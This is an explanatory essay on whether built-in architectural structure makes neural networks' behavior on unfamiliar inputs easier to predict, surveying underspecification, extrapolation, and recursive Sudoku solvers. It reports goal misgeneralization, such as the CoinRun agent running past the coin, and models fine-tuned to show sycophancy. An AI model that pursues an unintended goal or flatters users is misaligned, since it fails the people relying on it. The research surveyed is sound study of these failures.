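# Could built-in structure make AI behavior on unfamiliar inputs easier to predict?

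## What it means to predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers train it by repeatedly giving it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, and the weights are changed to increase the reward the agent collects. After training, engineers usually test the network on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. If the network scores well, they can expect it to do about as well, on average, on further examples of the same kind.

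Once deployed, a model may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. A car whose driving system learned on dry roads enters fog, or a user types something that resembles nothing in a language model's training data. An input of a kind that was absent or very rare in training is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Designers would like to know in advance how the network will behave on such inputs, but they can't learn this from the held-out score. Before training starts, they choose the network's architecture, meaning its parts, how they connect, and what each part can compute. Some architectures might make OOD behavior easier to predict than others.

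The usual standard of comparison is the transformer, the architecture of most language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the text, and a small network then reworks the result at each position. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The design does not specify a method for adding numbers or solving a maze. If a transformer can do these things, it learned how in training, and its designers may not know what method it uses.

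### Why examples never settle the rule

Suppose a rule assigns each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. A learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) count 19¹⁶ rules that fit these cases, about 288 quintillion, split evenly among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess that every number goes to itself, so 0 goes to 0. But the rule x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, fits the three cases equally well and sends 0 to 9.

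When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others, determines which one it adopts. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defines bias broadly as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. A learner with no bias in this sense could only repeat what it had seen.

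Philosophers know the problem from the word "grue", which Nelson Goodman invented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support two predictions about the first emerald examined after t, that it will be green and that it will be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't, but Goodman argued that this depends on the starting vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colors, as basic words would need a date to define "green".

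The same point makes a network's behavior harder to forecast. A rule is simple for a network if its architecture and training method make it easy to learn, and such a rule may not be one that a person finds natural.

Machine learning researchers call a problem underspecified when several rules fit the training data but disagree on new inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to any training procedure that could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from the more familiar failure in which a model learns a shortcut that works on the held-out data too. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Ink did correlate with cancer in that data, so using it improved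 the held-out score, and every copy of the classifier would probably have the same defect. Under underspecification, copies that differ only in their random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training) can score equally well on the held-out test but behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in every application they tested, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) still treats underspecification as a current problem in medical imaging.

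A small language-model experiment shows that models with the same test loss can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define these strings. The counting rule requires equal numbers of a's and b's, and the ordering rule forbids any a after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so no training string starts this way. The training objective therefore doesn't determine whether a model will still even up the counts when it continues the prompt, because any continuation is compatible with a perfect score. The trained transformers evened up the counts in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. The researchers then trained two more versions with an extra signal that pushed toward the counting rule or away from it. All three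 versions reached the same minimal test loss, but their behavior on the impossible prompts differed widely.

### Three standards of predictability

Someone who calls a network predictable could mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another.

*Agreement across training runs* means that copies trained with different random seeds behave alike on OOD inputs. When they do, the architecture and data determine the behavior rather than chance, so what engineers learn from one copy applies to the others. This is stricter than repeatability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures by checking whether an AI agent succeeds or fails consistently when given the same task several times. A model could pass that test perfectly even if a retrained copy consistently behaved differently from it.

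An *advance forecast* states what a model will do on OOD inputs before anyone runs it on them, and is then scored against the result. The forecaster can be a person, another program, or the model itself, as when Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. The evidence behind a forecast also varies. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a transformer's attention patterns on familiar data to forecast which of several rules it would follow on unfamiliar data. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends forecasting for general-purpose systems because fully verifying them is no longer feasible. The forecasts it proposes give only probabilities of success in particular circumstances.

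A *proved bound* is a mathematical proof that a model's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set. Some bounds are easy to prove. If the last step of a driving network clips the steering angle to ten degrees in either direction, no camera image can produce a larger angle, whatever the network's weights. The proof does not show that the angle the network chooses within that range is appropriate. It also covers only the stated set of inputs, so a proof about small changes in brightness does not extend to fog.

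A model can meet one of these standards without meeting another. Five copies may all stay within a proved limit but disagree about everything the limit leaves open. They may also all agree on a strange answer that nobody foresaw, although running one copy is then an easy way to predict the other four.

### Predictable is different from correct

In a hypothetical example, five trained copies of one architecture each answer 30% of some unfamiliar inputs correctly, while five copies of another score 10%, 35%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The second architecture is much more accurate on average, at 56%, but the first is easier to predict. A hospital that must install a single copy before the unfamiliar cases arrive would know that the first architecture will get about seven in ten of them wrong, and could send all such cases to a doctor. If it chose the second, its copy could be excellent or close to useless,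 and the held-out scores would look the same either way.

If the hospital can collect enough of the unfamiliar cases beforehand, it should test all five on them and keep the one that scores 95%. But it can't test them on cases that nobody thought to collect.

Two copies of a model can also have equal scores but succeed on different inputs. If each gets 30 inputs out of 100 right, they might share all 30 or none of them, so a comparison has to go input by input. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of trips. One fails as the road gets more winding and another as the fog thickens, while the failures of the last two follow no simple pattern. The owner of the first system can keep it off mountain roads, but the owner of the last has no similar way to tell which trips to avoid.

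Safety engineers have long valued predictable failure. Drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power, Rabanser and colleagues argue that it is better to have a system whose failures people can anticipate than one whose failures are rare but come as a surprise. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours, so engineers can't confirm the target through trial runs alone and have to reason about behavior they have not observed. Rabanser and colleagues also evaluated 15 AI models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

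A driving system that always turns left meets all three standards, so predictability is not good in itself. It is worth having when people can use it to foresee failures and design around them. How much capability is worth giving up for it depends on how serious an error would be.

### Goal misgeneralization and the CoinRun experiment

An agent can fail on unfamiliar inputs in a way that does more damage than a wrong answer. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities on out-of-distribution inputs but pursues the wrong goal.

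Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10, the only one in the game, when it reaches a coin. In the training levels the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. The levels differed in other respects, so the agent could not just memorize a sequence of moves, and it learned to play well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

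The reward was correct throughout training, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, so CoinRun is a case of underspecification that involves goals rather than answers. To test whether the agent had learned to head for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

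Langosco and colleagues classify an agent's behavior in a new environment as goal misgeneralization, rather than incompetence, if its path earns low reward and is better explained by assuming that the agent is pursuing some goal than by assuming that it is following a fixed, aimless policy. In a small grid world, they computed the probability that a policy was goal-directed. It was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

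An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one with no competence at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

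CoinRun does well on agreement even though the agent learned the wrong goal, since Langosco and colleagues report that its behavior was consistent across random seeds. On forecasting, a designer who reasoned from the reward function would have wrongly predicted that the agent would go for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it, but to make such a fix, a designer has to know which coincidence in the training data to break.

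Forecasting has since made some progress. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to seek objects of a given color and shape in small mazes, some of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Their forecasting method represents each agent with ten numbers, one for each color or shape, and simulates how training would change them. The method was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, but it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. The experiment was limited to toy mazes, and because each agent was trained with a single seed, it provides little evidence about whether a retrained copy would have the same preferences.

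Brown and Young found that shape drove their agents' choices more than color. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. The results don't contradict each other, because the objects and the training differed, but a forecaster who used either result as a rule of thumb would have predicted the other incorrectly.

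### What built-in structure might change

If too many rules fit the data, one remedy is an architecture that cannot represent some of them or cannot easily learn them. Four families of design attempt something like this. Recursive networks repeatedly apply the same layers to their own intermediate state, so a harder problem can get more rounds of the same computation. Modular networks divide a task among parts, each meant to handle a separable piece. Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to explicit rules, programs or logic that a person can read. Sparse networks use only a few of their parts for each input, or set nearly all their weights to exactly zero, so fewer parts can influence a given output.

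In the number puzzle, if the learner can use only rules of the form ax + b, the three cases leave exactly one candidate, which sends 0 to 0. Every retrained copy will give that answer, and anyone can predict it. If the learner can instead use only rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, a class of the same size (361 rules), one candidate again survives, but it sends 0 to 9. Both learners are perfectly predictable on the new input, but at most one of them is right. A looser restriction may not help at all. If the learner can use any cubic, 19 candidates survive, one for each possible answer. Structure helps prediction only if it rules out some answers on the inputs that matter, and it helps the learner answer correctly only if the assumptions built into it are true for those inputs.

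D'Amour and colleagues lean toward adding constraints. They call for methods that push training toward trustworthy biases suited to each application, and their results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on familiar data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues instead that restrictions, which make some rules impossible, are unnecessary and arguably harmful. He contrasts them with soft preferences, which leave every rule available but favor some. In work he cites, networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better when the data were only roughly symmetrical. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likewise holds that in large networks the soft preferences matter more than the hard limits. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" from the history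 of AI, that building in researchers' own ideas of how to think does not help in the long run.

These arguments about accuracy are strong, but they don't refute the whole case for structure. The guarantees that Wilson draws on limit a model's average error on data like its training data. Unlike the clipped steering angle, a soft preference cannot by itself support a proof about every input in a set, because the disfavored rules remain possible however strong the preference is.

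A restriction in a network's design may also fail to restrict the trained network. Training could spread each piece of a task across all the modules meant to keep the pieces apart. Even constraints that look strict can fail, as in convolutional networks, a standard design for images. These networks share weights across the picture so that shifting an object should only shift the network's response. Wilson notes that in practice the way they sample the image breaks this symmetry, and that transformers with no such constraint can satisfy it more closely after training.

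## How ordinary networks behave away from their training data

Built-in structure is only worth adding if ordinary networks are hard to predict without it. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained 270 small transformers on the same task and compared their behavior on inputs unlike any in training.

The task was to label strings of round brackets True or False. Under a counting rule, a string is True if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A stricter nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both, but ")(" passes only the counting rule, because its first symbol closes a bracket that was never open. Li and colleagues kept all strings that pass only the counting rule out of the training data, so a model could label every training string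 correctly by either rule. They then tested the models on 1,000 of these strings, which a model will label True if it counts and False if it checks nesting.

The transformers had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads (attention mechanisms that work side by side) in each layer. The researchers used three levels of weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights toward zero. They trained 15 copies of each of the 18 combinations, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training data.

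On the OOD strings, 66 models labeled everything True, as the counting rule requires. Only three labeled everything False, though 28, including those three, labeled at least 90% of the strings False. Another 18 used an unplanned rule, labeling a string True if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the False ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. The remaining 158 models fell somewhere between the counting and nesting extremes, although Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing because the models form visible clusters.

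No one-layer model learned to check nesting, two-layer models leaned toward it, and three-layer models varied greatly. Weight decay favored counting in models with one or three layers and checking nesting in models with two, so a forecaster could not assume that it favors the "simpler" rule. The number of heads made no significant difference. Even with all these settings fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the data order could shift the share of strings labeled False by more than 90 percentage points.

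So these transformers often fail the standard of agreement across training runs, although they agreed in some settings. For example, every one-layer model with weight decay learned to count. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Every LSTM labeled more than 60% of the OOD strings False, so none learned to count. This is some evidence that architecture can narrow the range of behavior, but the LSTMs also had more weights than the transformers.

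### Forecasting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues next tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings alone. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions, which suggests that the model checks nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labeled most out-of-distribution strings by the nesting rule. However, the method missed about a third of the models that followed this rule.

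The researchers also scored forecasts on models that had not been used to fit the forecaster. The score is the probability that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. Forecasts based on the attention heads scored 0.85. Forecasts based only on depth, number of heads and weight decay scored higher, at 0.95, because the forecaster had been fitted to other models with the same settings. Without such examples, their score fell to 0.54, while forecasts based on the attention heads still scored 0.73, so looking inside a model helped most when there were no similar models to learn from.

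A second experiment used 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" begins with "Does", but a model that just moves the first auxiliary verb will begin with "Doesn't". The training sentences fit both the correct rule and this simpler one. An analogous attention pattern scored 0.76 at predicting which rule a model had learned.

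Most of these heads interfered with the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly. Models whose heads always favored the offending positions then followed the nesting rule less, as expected if the heads help carry it out. But most of the relevant heads favored those positions only when the string also ended in a violation, and models with heads of this type followed the nesting rule *more* after the change. Their attention pattern was a good sign of the rule but not part of a circuit (the small set of parts that carries out a behavior) for nesting. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so a test on familiar data would have shown almost none of these effects.

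Li and colleagues' result means only that a forecaster doesn't always need to know the cause, and causal evidence can still be useful. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested methods for predicting whether a language model would answer correctly after changes such as typos or a switch of language. Methods based on internal features that causally affect the answer were more robust than the alternatives, and one did best in eight of ten tests.

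### Retrained image and medical models

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues had already found large disagreements in networks much larger than the tiny bracket classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also started with BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and ran its final ImageNet training 30 times. The copies of each network differed only in their random starting weights. The table gives their average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

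| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation made the ResNet-50 copies' scores differ about 24 times as much as they did on ordinary photographs. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores still spread out. The ResNet-50 copies scored nearly the same on ObjectNet, but two copies gave different answers to 51% of its pictures on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

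The same group trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of the copies were almost identically calibrated on images from the four camera types used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. Being almost identically calibrated means that their stated probabilities matched the real frequencies about equally well. Copies of a skin-condition model varied more on some skin types than on others, but chance could explain the difference for most skin types.

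This pattern also appears in newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six copies of a speech language model that differed only in the order of their training data and in which units were randomly switched off during training. Their word error rates differed by up to 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings and up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The copy that scored best on familiar recordings scored worst on Common Voice.

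Picking the copy that does best on one kind of unfamiliar data may not help with another kind. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed language models from the OLMo2 and OPT families through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and tested them on several sets of unfamiliar data. After controlling for performance on familiar data, they found no general trend in how scores on the different test sets were related. Scores on the same two sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

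### Drift toward a constant answer

Ordinary networks behave predictably in some ways on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift toward the answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same answer to every input. For a network that predicts a number and is penalized by the squared error, this best constant answer is the average of the training labels. For a typical classifier, it is the frequency of each label. If 60% of the training pictures show cats and 40% show dogs, the best constant answer is a 60% probability of cat and a 40% probability of dog.

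They found the drift in eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. They used convolutional networks for the images and a transformer for the text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers kept only unfamiliar reviews that had been misclassified, and models are often less confident when they are wrong.

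Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and adds fixed constants called biases. Training tunes the weights to a limited set of patterns in the training data. The internal signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those patterns, so the multiplication gives smaller numbers than usual. The effect compounds from layer to layer. If five layers in a row each pass on 80% of the usual strength, only about a third is left. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal at a late layer were exactly zero, and the result was close to the best constant answer.

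A designer can use this drift toward a constant answer by choosing a training objective whose best constant answer is safe. In one experiment, a network could name the object in a picture, for a reward of +1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training. Their predictions also drift toward a constant, but it is a guess about the object rather than a choice to abstain.

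There are two exceptions, and the first is serious. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits specifically to fool a classifier, the internal signals grew stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant, so a deliberate attacker can defeat this safeguard. The second exception involved networks that estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces produced the usual drift toward the constant, but adding speckled noise made the networks predict higher ages, perhaps because they had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

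Drift is also compatible with the disagreements that D'Amour and colleagues found. Two copies can both become unsure about a pixelated picture while one slightly favors "cat" and the other "dog". Kang and colleagues' finding lets a designer forecast which way predictions will move on average, but not how far they will move or what the network will answer for a particular picture.

### Straight lines beyond the training range

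A different regularity appears when a network has to predict a quantity for inputs larger than any in training. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces, so it must become a straight line far enough out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. For an idealized two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps, they proved that the slope in any direction away from zero approaches a constant, with the difference shrinking in proportion to one over the distance.

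Suppose a ReLU network has learned y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1, y is 1 and the curve's slope is 2. If the network continues at that slope, it predicts about 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9, and about 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

The theorem guarantees a straight line, but not that the line continues the slope at the edge of the training data. Networks typically did continue the trend there in experiments by Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), who trained small ReLU networks on a wave, a straight line and a quadratic curve, with five seeds each, in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Anyone who knows this can predict that a network trained on y = x² will be wrong outside its training data, and can make a good forecast of its output there.

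The same network's predictions can grow in a straight line on some unfamiliar inputs and settle to a constant on others. Xu and colleagues, who found the straight-line growth, considered inputs that get larger and larger, while Kang and colleagues, who found the constant predictions, mostly considered strange pictures with ordinary pixel values. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its input exactly doubles its output, so the output follows a straight line in every direction from zero. In directions unlike the training data, that line can be nearly flat. A strange picture of normal brightness then produces an output near zero, but the same picture with its pixel values multiplied by a million could produce a very large one. In a related explanation by Ziomek and colleagues, a network with very many input dimensions has a roughly constant output for inputs of moderate size, and most unfamiliar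 inputs may be of moderate size.

Adding layer normalization, a small change to the architecture, can stop this growth. It shifts and rescales the numbers inside a layer to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which discards their overall size. Ziomek and colleagues proved that if an infinitely wide network has even one layer normalization step, its expected output stays bounded across all possible inputs. Without that step, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

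This comes close to a proved bound in the sense used here, but the expectation is an average over random starting weights and the proof assumes infinite width. The same paper proves that a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the training data well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs. An engineer therefore can't use the theorem to guarantee that a particular trained network's outputs stay bounded. Clipping the output, as in the steering example, would guarantee this.

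In practice, layer normalization helped on some problems. When networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural property of larger ones, it raised the share of variation they explained from 31% to 50%. But for y = x², the error of a prediction that levels off keeps growing as x moves further from the training data.

### Matching the design to the algorithm

ReLU networks follow straight lines away from their training data, so Xu and colleagues reasoned that these networks should extrapolate well if the architecture handles the nonlinear part of a task and the network has to learn only a linear part. They tested this on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each point by running a small network on information from its neighbors and combining the results.

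The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest routes works in a similar way. For each town, it takes every neighbor's current distance from the start, adds the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest total. If one neighbor is 7 km from the start along a 2 km road and another is 4 km from the start along a 6 km road, the totals are 9 and 10, so it keeps 9. A graph network that combines results by taking the minimum only has to learn the addition. Addition is linear, so the learned part can stay correct for roads much longer than those in the training data. Most graph networks sum the results instead, so their learned part would also have to make up for the missing minimum, which isn't a linear task.

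Both designs did well on graphs like those in training. On graphs with new sizes, shapes and road lengths, the networks that took the minimum did much better. But they still needed suitable training data, and their errors rose when the training graphs had very few or very many links. Even a plain ReLU network learning a linear rule can fail if its training examples don't vary in every direction. Building in an operation such as the minimum also requires the designer to know roughly how to solve the problem.

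Sometimes the designer can supply the structure through the inputs instead. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained identical networks on one cycle of a sine wave and tested them on the next cycle. Networks that received the plain number x had an average error of 155.9%, which varied by only about 4 points across three seeds, so they were wrong in much the same way each time. Networks that received the sine and cosine of x had an error of 0.3%. Both kinds had an error of 0.3% on the training range. Using the sine and cosine as inputs builds in the assumption that the pattern repeats. If the data had come from a certain polynomial that stays within about 1% of the sine wave over the training range and then diverges sharply, the predictions of the sine-and-cosine networks would have been off by 99.8%.

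Good inputs also may not help if the model is unsuitable. In another test, the researchers trained models on noisy data from y = x² with x between 1 and 2, then asked for predictions up to x = 10. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, and linear regression on the logarithms had an error of only 3.2%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than its 85.1% on the raw numbers.

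Testing on the training range may not reveal which assumption is right. Suppose two candidate curves typically differ by ε there, and each of n measurements has random noise of size σ. Aguilar and colleagues proved that no test can identify the true curve with probability above Φ(√n × ε / (2σ)) in both cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, the limit is about 60%, not much better than guessing. Measurements just outside the range, where the curves begin to separate, can be far more informative.

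### Language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of the edge slope, but language models show something like the drift toward a constant. In a later study, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on quiz questions, some about facts the model had not learned in its original training. It couldn't work out the answers to these, but it could lower its training loss by learning what such answers usually look like. When it was then given new questions about unfamiliar facts, its answers resembled the ones it had been trained to give for these questions.

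The researchers could control this behavior by changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions. When they labeled those questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer as new questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the label to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model's answers no longer depended on familiarity. In a multiple-choice test, they made either B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question, and the model moved toward guessing B and C about equally often on unfamiliar new questions. The new questions were of the same type as the training questions, so this experiment did not test unfamiliar kinds of task, only unfamiliar facts.

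Recent work tries to forecast broader changes in behavior. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to show a trait, such as sycophancy, in one subject area, and measures how often the trait appears in others. Across several model families, the relationship between the rates is a straight line if each rate is converted to the matching point on a bell curve (so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Fitting that line to earlier models could help a forecaster estimate how far a trait will spread in a new one.

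Forecasts made without such measurements have been less accurate. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read descriptions of fine-tuning experiments and predicted how training one trait would change others. Its best forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. Results from other models that had received the fine-tuning predicted the changes better, much as earlier copies did in the bracket experiment.

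*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that estimates unintended behavior from the training data before any fine-tuning. In one test, searches of the data for suspicious keywords or meanings gave no warning, while the new method predicted the behavior would appear at a rate of 23.2%. The actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%.

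## Small recursive puzzle solvers that fail on easy puzzles

Xu and colleagues' shortest-route networks had a built-in loop that repeated the same update, and each update included a built-in step that took a minimum. Two small recursive puzzle solvers from 2025 have only the built-in loop, so training alone determines what they do on each pass.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HRM, a model with only 27 million weights, trained on about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle. HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, while the language models compared with it, all from early 2025, solved none. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which is simpler, has 5 to 7 million weights and solved up to 87.4% of the same test puzzles.

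### How the loop works

HRM converts a puzzle into a list of numbers, x, and keeps a second list, z, as its internal state. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, write one pass through the network as

next z = F(z, x)

The state starts at a fixed value z₀. The first pass gives z₁ = F(z₀, x), the second gives z₂ = F(z₁, x), and so on, with the same weights in F each time. An output layer can turn any of these states into a completed grid. After each pass, a small extra unit estimates whether to halt, up to a maximum of 16 passes. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that the released code uses this estimate only in training. In tests the model almost always runs every pass, so if it solves a puzzle on the third pass, it usually runs 13 more, any of which could make the answer wrong.

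Each pass of HRM contains a smaller loop. A "low-level" module updates its part of the state twice, a "high-level" module updates another part once, and then both repeat the sequence. Wang and colleagues compare this to fast and slow processing in the brain. TRM's design does not rely on that comparison and uses one two-layer network for both jobs. The network keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. Each pass has three cycles, and in each cycle the network revises the notes six times and then the answer once.

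### Why a correct answer should stay put

The training program compares HRM's grid with the right answer after every pass and adjusts the weights each time. An exact adjustment would require tracing the error back through every earlier update, which means storing all the intermediate states. Wang and colleagues instead use the one-step gradient, an approximation that traces the error through only the last update of each module and treats everything before that as a constant.

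The justification for the one-step gradient relies on fixed points. A fixed point is a state z* that another pass leaves unchanged, so z* = F(z*, x). Suppose the state is a single number and F(z) = 0.2z + w, where w is a weight. The fixed point is w/0.8, or 1.25w, so raising w by 1 raises the fixed point by 1.25. The one-step gradient ignores the effect of w on earlier passes and gives 1, which is close enough to train with. If the 0.2 were 0.9, the true effect would be 10, but the one-step gradient would still give 1. In both cases, the calculation is valid only if the network has reached a fixed point.

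So the theory requires correct answers to be fixed points, meaning that another pass over a solved puzzle changes nothing. This property is also desirable in any solver that keeps running after it has finished.

Nothing in the architecture enforces this. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that HRM makes only four updates before using the one-step gradient, a shortcut that relies on the state having settled, and that in Wang and colleagues' own example the state was still moving. TRM doesn't rely on the state settling because it traces the error back through a full cycle of seven updates. On Sudoku-Extreme, replacing the one-step gradient with this method raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

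### Failure with one blank cell

Ren and Liu tested the assumption by taking completed Sudoku grids and blanking out a single row or a single cell. A person would find these puzzles trivial, but HRM kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time. In one example, it had the right answer after the first two passes and then changed it to a wrong one. Less often, it got a puzzle with one blank cell wrong on every pass. This is possible because the network produces all 81 digits, including the ones it was given.

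These easy puzzles were out-of-distribution because HRM had trained only on extremely hard Sudokus. The one-step gradient trained each pass separately to get from its current state to the full solution. Ren and Liu argue that the network was therefore trained on few nearly finished grids until late in training, when its own passes began to produce them. A forecast of its behavior based on how hard people find a puzzle would have been wrong.

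They fixed this by adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The failures on simple puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the very hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The loop allowed the network to stop at a correct answer, but the network needed suitable data to learn to do so. A different structural change would have limited the errors without any new data. If the last step copied the given digits into the output, a puzzle with one blank could have at most one wrong cell, whatever the weights.

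### False fixed points

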